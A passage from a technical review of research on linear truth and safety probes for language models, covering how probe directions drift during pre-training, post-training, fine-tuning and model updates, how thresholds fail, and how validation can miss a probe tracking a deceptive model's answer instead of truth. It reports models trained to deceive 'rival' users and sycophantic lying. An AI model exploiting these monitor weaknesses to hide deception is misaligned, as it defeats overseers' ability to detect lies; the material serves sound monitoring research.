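Small transformers trained on English sentences about one kind of fact at a time, such as where people work, also memorized the facts quickly and encoded truth later. In one model, probe accuracy rose early, dipped and then rose again.

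This abrupt reorganization directly concerns truth and happens long after the model has learned the facts. But it creates a truth direction rather than breaking an existing probe. A probe fitted at batch 5,000 would fail its first validation.

In a large model, the change was much less abrupt. Ravfogel and colleagues gave checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B a series of four statements and refitted a probe to tell whether the first three were true or false. They also measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly.

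| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 120,000 | 84% | 0.84 |
| 130,000 | 86% | 0.78 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here. The truth signal builds up over many layers, and there is no sign that normalization produces it. The measurements are also noisy. The untrained network scored 0.38, when it should have been close to 0.5, and the AUROC dropped by 0.05 late in training before recovering, so a real jump of that size would be hard to recognize.

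Howe found that Pythia models had acquired induction heads by step 1,000, but the probe was still no better than guessing at that checkpoint. In this model, the formation of induction heads, the best-known transition in pre-training, came before there was a truth direction worth monitoring.

### Truth probes across pre-training

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, refitted probes at 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. One set of probes separated true from false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The accuracy of these probes rose early in pre-training and then fluctuated.

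Qian and colleagues also tested whether a direction from an earlier checkpoint still worked in a later model. They took the difference between the average activations of true and false answers at the halfway checkpoint, then added it to the activations of the finished chat model. The share of the chat model's answers that another model judged truthful rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% using a direction taken from the chat model itself. The halfway direction still worked, but the truth direction could have changed a lot between the two models, because the researchers could tune how strongly they applied the older one.

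The most precise figures come from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They built pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as whether Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps, and trained probes on up to a million of them. They report probe error, which is 1 minus the AUROC. It fell throughout the training of OLMo-3, a family of open models:

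| Point in training | Probe error, 7B | Probe error, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first pre-training stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of the second stage | 0.105 | Not reported |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Some of this improvement probably comes from the model learning more facts. A model that has no information about where Darnell served can't represent either statement as true, and no probe can correct for that. So the error could fall even if the truth direction didn't change.

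Better decoding doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia-1.4B lists of six pairs, such as "lock: balance", followed by distracting text, and asked for the partner of one item. When the model answered incorrectly, a refitted probe found the right answer in 75 of 330 cases at step 1,000 and 225 of 272 by the end of training. The probe improved far more than the model's answers did. They studied word pairs rather than truth, and chose the best layer separately at each checkpoint, but the same gap could appear with a truth probe.

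### Change after accuracy levels off

Accuracy is a poor measure of change once it is close to its maximum. If two classes have unit noise and their averages are 4 apart, a probe halfway between them is right 97.7% of the time. Doubling the distance to 8 can raise this by only 2.3 percentage points.

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) instead proposes measuring how much noise a probe can tolerate. The method fits a probe to clean activations, then adds random noise of increasing size to the test activations. The *critical noise* is the smallest tested level at which accuracy falls below 60%, and a low value means the representation is fragile.

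Reblitz-Richardson tried this on moral language, using pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The tests used OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. Accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there. During that plateau, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which seems to reflect a large change that did not show up in accuracy.

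Most of that change disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size as a control. Critical noise then rose only from 13.8 to 15.0 over the same period. This control was needed because noise of a given size does more damage when activations are small. If training halved every activation and changed nothing else, critical noise would halve too.

This problem seems to affect comparisons between checkpoints at the same layer too, although Reblitz-Richardson considers raw noise levels safe for those and sees a problem only in comparing different layers. Raw critical noise fell in the early, middle and late layers, so if rescaling flattened the trend, the size of the activations must have changed within layers during training. A developer watching for reorganization would be comparing checkpoints in this way, and should rescale first.

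The change in scale could still matter to a frozen probe, because it can move scores across the probe's fixed threshold.

One result held after rescaling. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint on fables, ordinary nonmoral text, or repeated moral declarations such as "Stealing is wrong". Peak probe accuracy was 74% or 75% in each case, but the model trained on declarations tolerated the least noise. Its critical noise after rescaling was 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% interval for its difference from the model trained on fables barely excluded zero.

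So fragility can show differences that accuracy misses. But like other measures based on refitted probes, it wouldn't reveal a rotation that had broken a frozen probe. Random noise that is equal in every direction does the same damage before and after a rotation, so critical noise would stay the same.

### What post-training changes

In Wu and Wei's experiments, post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made plain facts easier for probes to read. The improvement was larger when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, probe error on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16. Probes also did better on the post-trained versions of all seven Qwen2.5 model sizes.

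Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a change in the other direction for *sycophantic lies*, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. To collect these, they asked a model a science question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

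Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Probes trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together still did well in the chat models, so these models still encoded the information needed to detect sycophantic lies. Post-training had moved sycophantic lying away from the directions that separate ordinary true and false statements.

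This combination complicates re-validation because a developer who tested only plain facts after post-training could conclude that truth had become easier to read, even though a probe trained on those facts had become worse at detecting a kind of lie that matters more. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5, so a difference between model families doesn't fully explain the contrast with Wu and Wei's results.

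Ying and colleagues also show that the ordinary angle between two probes can be misleading. They weight it by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb)).

The weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, but their weighted cosine is 0.998 because the activations hardly vary along the axis on which the probes disagree. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

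The clearest evidence on when a direction moves during post-training comes from a study of evaluation awareness rather than truth. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured a direction meant to show whether a model represents itself as being tested. They averaged the differences in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

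They repeated this on the base version of OLMo-3 and after each of three post-training stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and training for reasoning. The ordinary cosine between the base direction and the later ones was 0.72 at 7B (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 at 32B (about 34 degrees). Among the three later directions, it was at least 0.998 (less than 4 degrees), so most of the turn occurred between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning.

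In the earlier example, where the class averages are 3 apart, turning the truth direction by 44 degrees would lower a frozen probe's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.94. This is only a rough guide, because the cosines are unweighted and, at several layers of the OLMo models, the direction did worse than chance at separating test prompts from ordinary conversations.

Wu and Wei's results for truth fit the same timing. With a million labels, the three post-trained versions of OLMo-3 at each size had probe errors within 0.002 of each other, so supervised fine-tuning had already produced the improvement.

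### Sudden changes and missing checkpoints

These results don't show whether supervised fine-tuning moves a truth direction suddenly or gradually. Heidari and colleagues compared the model only before and after that stage, and Ying and colleagues compared only base and chat versions. This matters little for re-validation, since a developer can schedule a test after fine-tuning in either case.

Pre-training has the same gap on a larger scale. Wu and Wei tested only six checkpoints from OLMo-3 7B's first stage, which lasted about 1.4 million steps, so the checkpoints were about 280,000 steps apart on average. The error they measured fell, but it could have fallen smoothly, in one large jump, or in several small ones.

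The series with more closely spaced checkpoints show little sign of a late jump. Qian and colleagues, with 360 checkpoints, describe an early rise followed by fluctuation. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the average accuracy of the single-word moral probe rose from 59% at the start to 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000. The rise therefore took several 1,000-step intervals, although Reblitz-Richardson calls the onset "step-like" and says the probe reached its plateau within one.

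Harder pairs, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother, became readable more gradually. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that models acquire a distinction suddenly when single words reveal it, and gradually when it depends on how words combine. Truth usually depends on the combination, since "Paris" alone is neither true nor false, so under this hypothesis truth directions should usually form gradually. The one-layer model of Ravfogel and colleagues is a counterexample, because its truth direction depended on matching two tokens but still appeared abruptly.

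That model had only one kind of fact to learn, which may explain the difference. If a large model starts tracking truth for capitals, languages and employers at different times, each change could be abrupt while a probe tested on all of them improves smoothly. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest another reason for the gradual rise in Pythia: new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. Refitting a separate probe for each kind of fact at each of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints could help distinguish the two explanations. Comparing the resulting probe directions across checkpoints, using the weighted cosine, would also show how far each one had moved.

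## Frozen probes measured again after the model has changed

The direct test of a frozen probe is to run the same labelled examples through the model before and after a change and compare the probe's scores. Results so far range from almost no loss to complete failure, and only a few concern truth.

### Quantization and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan trained linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and changed the models in twelve ways. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among harmless ones that sound unsafe, but none tested whether statements were true.

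Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a model's original weights. Duan trained three adapters for each model (on general instructions, on safety, and on removing personal information) and tested each both as an add-on and merged into the weights. For the seventh, QLoRA, Duan trained an adapter on top of a quantized model.

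Duan scored 2,520 "cells", each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
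| LoRA adapter, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The fine-tuning percentages are less certain than they would be with 1,680 independent cells. All 1,680 cells come from eight trained adapters, and the merged cells nearly duplicate the others because merging an adapter made almost no difference.

Duan attributes the contrast to the fact that quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs. That can't be the whole explanation, because rotating the residual stream preserves the outputs exactly and still breaks a probe. Quantization also keeps the weights close to their old values, which probably keeps the activations close to theirs.

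Across all twelve updates, the personal-information probes had large drops in 57% of cells, the harmfulness probes in 36%, the high-stakes probes in 21% and the unsafe-prompt probes in 8%. Part of this difference comes from how good the probes were to begin with. The personal-information probes started at a median AUROC of 0.848 and the unsafe-prompt probes at 0.993. If an update turned both directions by 45 degrees, with equal noise in every direction, the first AUROC would fall by 0.08 and the second by 0.035, so only the first would count as a large drop. The same calculation puts the other two sets of probes in between, in the order that Duan found. But the measured median falls were further apart, at 0.089 and 0.005, so the personal-information direction probably did move more than the unsafe-prompt direction.

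Duan also refitted probes in 42 cells to distinguish drift from erasure, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80, a refitted probe with that recovery would reach about 0.947. The models had therefore kept most of the information, but the old probes were reading it along the wrong direction.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

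Refitting a probe requires labelled examples. *Realignment* only requires running the old and new models on the same prompts:

1. Collect a set of prompts, without labels.
2. Run each prompt through both models and record the activation at the probe's layer, h from the old model and h′ from the new one.
3. Fit a matrix A and a vector c so that Ah′ + c comes as close as possible to h on average.
4. To monitor a new prompt, run it through the new model, apply the map to its activation, and give the result to the frozen probe.

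Suppose two prompts had activations (3, 1) and (−2, 1) in the old model, and the probe's direction is (1, 0), so their scores were 3 and −2. In the new model their activations are (−1, 6) and (−1, −4), and the frozen probe gives both a score of −1. The map (u, v) → (v/2, −u) sends the new activations back to (3, 1) and (−2, 1), which restores the old scores. A rotation alone would give (6, 1) and (−4, 1), which restores the order of the prompts but doubles their scores.

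Realignment also helps to diagnose the failure. If the frozen probe's weights are w, its score on a mapped activation is

w · (Ah′ + c) = (Aᵀw) · h′ + w · c,

so the map and the frozen probe together are just another linear probe on the new model, with weights Aᵀw. If that combination works, the information must still be there in a form that a linear probe can use.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Random rotations, and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations, made the scores much worse, so the success depended on pairing the activations correctly.

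Duan's test for a repair was lenient. A repair passed if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 and returned to 0.71 would pass. The typical repair was much better. The personal-information probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found more severe drift in models that were still training. Probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (the matrix and vector of step 3) restored their performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. A full repair also had to stretch or skew the space along roughly 16 to 64 directions. So the pure rotation that leaves loss and LLC unchanged explains at most part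 of this drift.

Dingeto also produced a clear case of erasure, in which training a model to bring its activations closer to a reconstruction of them removed content that probes had been able to read. Freshly fitted probes lost accuracy too, so no linear map could have repaired the old ones. The model's ability to predict text did not change, so monitoring its loss would not have revealed the erasure.

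Dingeto proposes letting the training signal pass from probe to model. The model trains together with small linear classifiers, and their error is part of its loss, which pushes it to keep the chosen content readable. In Pythia-160M, with 64 chosen words as the content, independently fitted probes then reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra loss. Text-prediction loss rose by about 0.01 nats. Applying this method to truth would require labels throughout training, and with those labels, as in the vault example, the model might learn to keep "people would accept this" readable instead of truth.

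### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether a probe's fixed threshold still works after a model update. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign ones. Then they replaced the model with a later public version and kept the probe and threshold unchanged. The updates included the step from a base model to its chat version, upgrades between releases, and single stages of post-training.

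In 18 main cells, no AUROC moved by more than 0.0058, so all these probes were still fine by Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells and fell by more than half in another. The largest rise was from the base to the chat version of Mistral-7B, where the share of benign prompts the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while its AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911.

A uniform shift in the scores is enough to cause this. Suppose benign prompts have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful prompts have a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is then about 0.92, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 37% of harmful ones. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but the threshold now flags every prompt whose old score was above 1.03, which is 15% of benign prompts and 83% of harmful ones.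 In the Mistral case, the share of harmful prompts flagged rose from 40% to 79%.

The opposite shift is more dangerous because the monitor misses more of what it should flag. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC (0.978 to 0.973). With a similar drop, a truth probe that flags false statements would miss about half of the ones it used to catch.

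Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. If the benign scores above kept their mean of 0 but their standard deviation grew to 1.5, the threshold would flag 6% of them. Shire and Kim examined 120 cells, including some at other layers, where the false-positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. A shift in the mean alone reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 32 cells, while a shift combined with a change in spread did so in 103.

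Comparing the two models' activations as a whole did not give a reliable warning. In the upgrade from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the false-positive rate tripled even though a standard measure of similarity between representations was at least 0.993 in every layer. A value of 1 on this measure means the representations are identical up to rotation and overall scale.

A bad threshold is simple to repair. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine cells where they tried this, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold does not always restore detection. In the Mistral case, the probe ended up catching 35% of harmful prompts, slightly below the original 40%.

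Realignment worked less well for this purpose. Two kinds of map were tested. One was fitted with ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalizes large entries, and the other allowed only rotations and reflections. Both preserved AUROC in every case, but the ridge maps left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 models or datasets tested, and the rotations and reflections did so in 13 of 27. One likely reason for the ridge result is that ridge regression pulls its predictions towards the average, which changes the spread of the scores. Duan's 111 successful repairs were judged on AUROC, so a developer who relied on them would still have to reset the threshold.

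### Probes that kept working

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes that lasted longest. They predict from a model's activations whether it will answer a question correctly, so developers can skip the slow step of generating answers. A probe trained on OLMo-3 7B at step 200,000 had an average AUROC over six benchmarks of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the last pre-training checkpoint. The AUROC of a probe for Apertus-8B fell from 0.781 at step 400,000 to 0.743 at step 2,627,000.

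The probe held up impressively well, but it was a small transformer that reads the activations from every layer, not a linear probe. Linear probes averaged only 0.58 on the checkpoint they were fitted to. Another design, which made small adjustments to the model's weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the same period of OLMo-3's training.

The probe may also detect how hard a question is rather than how well the model can handle it. Difficult questions mostly stay difficult, so such a probe would keep its AUROC even if it missed every change in the model. A test by Liu and colleagues gives some evidence for this. They added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, which lowered its actual success rate from 50% to 29%. The probe's predicted rate fell only from 52% to 46%, and its AUROC stayed around 0.76.

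Even so, the probe's weights were fixed, so a large rotation of the residual stream should have ruined it. The probe kept working, which suggests that OLMo-3's activations stayed in roughly the same coordinates for more than a million steps. In Dingeto's training experiments, 1,500 steps were enough to break a probe, perhaps partly because the models were much smaller.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that a probe can keep working or stop working after the same model is post-trained, depending on which token the probe reads. Laubrock compared six open base models with their post-trained versions, using probes that detect whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Each prompt contained the text followed by a question about who wrote it. Some probes read the activations at the tokens of the text, and others read those at the last token of the prompt, just before the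 model answers.

Laubrock measures performance as d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations, calculated from the AUROC. At the tokens of the text, moving a probe between the base model and the post-trained one lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token, the average loss in the upper third of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. For a probe that starts with a d′ of 2, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.92, a loss of 0.15 lowers the AUROC to 0.90, a loss of 1 lowers it to 0.76, and a loss of 1.9 lowers it to 0.53.

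Many of the probes at the text tokens had perfect scores, which can hide a loss. Short chat messages were the most informative texts because their scores were well below the maximum, and there the largest loss in any model was 0.16. Laubrock also standardized each model's activations separately before applying the probe, which removes the kind of shift that ruined thresholds for Shire and Kim. So these results show that the direction survived at the text tokens, but not that a fully frozen probe would have kept its false-positive rate.

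Laubrock also tested probes for whether a statement is true, but only at the last token. The average loss for truth and the other additional judgments was between 0.5 and 1.1 in the upper layers. In those layers, OLMo 2 had no loss on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

### Truth probes on models with altered beliefs

The closest test of a frozen truth probe comes from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, by Peter Nutter, Dani Roytburg and colleagues. They changed what models believe by training them on synthetic documents that describe an invented reality, including a company called Nexus Research. They either trained the finished chat model directly or used *grafting*, which means training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting weight change to the chat model. They fitted truth probes to the unmodified chat model and used them on the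 edited models without refitting.

The probes still worked well on plain factual statements. For Qwen3-14B, AUROC started at 1.000, averaged 0.991 in the grafted models, and ranged from 0.968 to 0.985 in the directly trained ones. With a generic system prompt in front of the statements, AUROC fell more, from 0.975 to 0.934 and 0.893. The perfect starting score matches the probes' score on their own training statements, so the plain test was probably easy.

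The probes became worse at distinguishing real things from fictional or made-up ones in statements such as "Harry Potter exists in the real world." For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75 after grafting and to 0.65 after direct training. For Llama-3.3-70B, it barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.83 after grafting and to 0.82 after direct training.

Part of the drop in AUROC could reflect a change in what the models represent as true rather than a failure of the probe. Direct training had also changed the models' answers. Asked whether Harry Potter is real, Qwen3-14B gave "real" a probability of 1% before the training and 55% afterwards. If the model had come to represent Harry Potter as real, a probe that accurately tracked this representation would classify the claim as true, and its AUROC against the facts would fall.

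The details fit this only partly. In the model's answers, direct training left real things at about 91% and raised made-up ones from 6% to 60%. The probe's average score for real things, however, fell from 76% to 60%, while its average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. If the probe had just followed the new beliefs, its scores should have changed mostly for made-up things. Some drift in the probe seems likely, although the model's answers are not a perfect guide to what it represents either.

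Further training could also improve the frozen probes' performance. Nutter and colleagues then trained the edited models to hide the behavior they had learned from the documents. After one version of this training, the frozen probes separated real from unreal things in Qwen3-14B with an AUROC of 0.91, higher than in the model they were fitted on.

### Position, target and kind of update

| Study | What the probe detects | Where it reads | What changed the model | Effect on the old probe's ranking |
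|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Four safety-related properties | Last token of the chat prompt | Fine-tuning with adapters | Large drops in 43–54% of cells |
| Shire and Kim | Harmful prompts | Average over the prompt's tokens | New releases and post-training | AUROC within 0.006 |
| Laubrock | Authorship | Tokens of the text | Post-training | Small loss |
| Laubrock | Authorship, truth, fake reviews | Last token of the prompt | Post-training | Mostly large losses |
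| Nutter and colleagues | Truth | Last token of the statement | Training on synthetic documents | Small loss on plain facts |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether the model will succeed | Every layer | Pre-training | Small loss |

Token position accounts for much of the disagreement. Laubrock provides the best evidence because it compares positions within the same models. Post-training changes how a model answers, so it makes sense that activations change most just before the answer begins. Duan's probes read the last token and often failed. Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt, and their rankings survived much more extensive changes than those made by a small adapter. In a smaller test of 12 cells, Duan found that probes reading the model's response lost 0.08 in AUROC, compared with 0.03 for probes reading the prompt. This is a problem for monitoring whether a model's own answers are honest.

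Results also depend on how researchers choose and fit the probe. Shire and Kim picked the best layer for each model and trained on 3,200 prompts, while Duan tested six fixed layers with fewer than 600 training prompts. Shire and Kim, too, saw AUROC fall by up to 0.11 at layers other than the best one.

How well a frozen probe works after the model changes depends on what it detects, even when everything else is the same. Duan's personal-information and unsafe-prompt probes differed in this way, so it is risky to apply a failure rate for harmfulness probes to truth probes. Only two studies, one by Laubrock and one by Nutter and colleagues, tested truth probes, and neither followed a strictly frozen one through ordinary post-training.

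The kind of training data can matter more than the amount. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions (the Alpaca dataset) and on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF). After 100 steps, the false-positive rate across layers was typically off target by a factor of about 1.4 with the general data and about 4.6 with the safety data. In both cases, the average activation moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction. With the safety data, it moved further and at slightly less of a right angle, and the small component along the probe's direction was enough to make the threshold unreliable.

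A direction can also turn a long way without making a probe fail. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, using probes that separate reasoning problems from questions of fact. Probes fitted to each model separated the classes perfectly, but the average cosine between the two models' probe directions was 0.445, an angle of about 64 degrees. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts also reached an AUROC of 0.99. When classes are that easy to separate, many different directions can separate them, and the old one may still be among them.

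### How quickly the probes failed

None of these experiments shows a probe failing at a sudden transition. Most of them compare a model only before and after an update, so they cannot distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

Comparing frozen probes across the stages of post-training shows roughly when they degrade. In OLMo-2 7B, the false-positive rate of Shire and Kim's probe rose about sixfold between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, although the prompt format changed at the same point. Across four later stages, in OLMo-2 and another model, the rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its previous value. Shire and Kim also describe a concurrent study that carried frozen probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and found most of the loss after the supervised stage. This agrees with Heidari and colleagues' finding for the evaluation-awareness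 direction.

The damage can come very early in supervised fine-tuning. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the safety data for 25, 100 and 400 steps. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate was typically off by a factor of about 10, which was worse than after 100 steps. A developer who tested the probe only at the end of the run would have missed the worst period. Because there were no measurements before step 25, the experiment doesn't show whether the change was abrupt or steady.

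Liu and colleagues have the most complete pre-training series, with eight OLMo-3 checkpoints about 200,000 steps apart. The AUROC of their earliest probe stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 throughout. Because the probe still worked at the last checkpoint, no reorganization after step 200,000 can have permanently disabled it, so the wide spacing is less of a problem here than it was for dating transitions. The series starts long after induction heads normally form, so it doesn't show how the earlier and better-known transitions would affect a probe.

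## What a second validation can and cannot establish

Suppose a detector raises its alarm just after a change that matters. The developer runs the frozen probe on a few hundred labelled statements and gets an AUROC of 0.99. That rules out the simplest failures, such as a truth direction that has rotated away from the probe's direction. But the probe could get the same score by tracking another property that agrees with the truth on every test statement.

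### Two probes with the same validation score

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game. A system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the answer.

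| Trial | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for | Output of a probe that tracks the bit | Output of a probe that tracks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A validation set of only ally trials cannot distinguish these two probes, although they disagree on every rival trial. Any probe fitted only on ally trials has the same ambiguity, which is called perfect aliasing.

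Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave false answers on every rival trial, then fitted probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt. In the final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so they ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained information about the truth, but the ally-only probes had learned to track something closer to the model's answer.

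The comparison isn't quite even, because the second set of probes had about 700 training examples instead of about 350. The prompt also states the bit, so a perfect score may show only that the final layer keeps a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But in this version, rewards never produced a model that deceived reliably.

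Probes fitted on ally trials don't always fail on rival trials. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. The labels alone therefore don't determine what a probe learns, which also depends on the model.

This makes refitting a probe after an alarm risky. In another experiment, Jayabahu kept Llama-3.1-8B's weights fixed and varied the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one wording, a frozen probe and a refitted one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. A developer who validated only on ally trials could replace a good probe with a bad one and see a perfect score both times. Freezing isn't always safer, though. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial when the prompt stated the bit scored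 as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

The failure can also be sudden. During three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, final-layer probes fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on rival trials until the model was deceiving more than 90% of rivals. In two of the runs, the AUROC fell below 0.1 within two checkpoints of its first drop. A trigger is meant to catch this kind of event, but re-validating on ally trials alone could easily miss it, because the bit and the answer still match on those trials.

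A larger validation set helps only if it contains more cases where the two readings differ, so no size is enough if they always agree. If they agree on a share p of cases and a useful test needs n disagreements, the set needs about n/(1 − p) cases. For 25 disagreements, that means 500 cases if the readings agree 95% of the time and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time.

### Cases that nobody can label

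Jayabahu could label the rival trials because the experiment set the bit, but a developer often can't do the equivalent. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the labels may not determine whether the AI learns to recognize correct code or code that the engineer would approve.

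Suppose the engineer who labels the test programs can find every bug the model recognizes, until further training enables the model to recognize subtler bugs that the engineer misses. The old programs and their labels are still valid, so a probe for "this code is correct" and a probe for "an engineer would approve this code" both still pass. The probes differ only on programs with the subtler bugs, which the engineer would label as correct. If the test includes any of these programs, the correctness probe will be marked wrong for rejecting them.

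A jump in capability creates the cases that matter without supplying labels for them. The best-tested alarms forecast such jumps, so they would trigger re-validation just as the old validation set was becoming less adequate. Better experts or slower checks would let people label more cases, but the model might still go beyond what they can label. This problem can arise without training pressure against the probe, though such pressure could make it worse.

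A faithful probe follows what the model represents as true, so it *should* be wrong when the model is wrong. Correct answers are therefore not quite the right standard for the probe, even where people know them. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested what happens when an answer's correctness differs from the model's judgement of it. Lu collected correct and incorrect answers from four models, then prompted each model to judge whether its own answers were right. The informative cases were correct answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged correct.

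Lu fitted directions using only correctness labels, on either math problems or questions about films, and tested them on the other subject. In all eight tests, the directions tended to rank wrong answers the models had endorsed above correct ones the models had rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. The directions followed the models' judgement more than the facts and failed to detect correctness in these cases, but a faithful probe might behave the same way. Lu notes that a model's judgement could also reflect commitment to an answer it has already given, and a deceptive model could misreport it.

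### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose nodes stand for facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward, and whose arrows show what influences what. A fact is *latent* for the developers if they can't observe it directly. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the fact, and *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make calls that are honest but not truthful.

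A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. The reward can depend only on what the developers observe. In practice it comes from an evaluator, who rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's own best guess. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it gets the highest possible expected reward in all of them.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such agents:

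- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will reproduce them instead of answering honestly.
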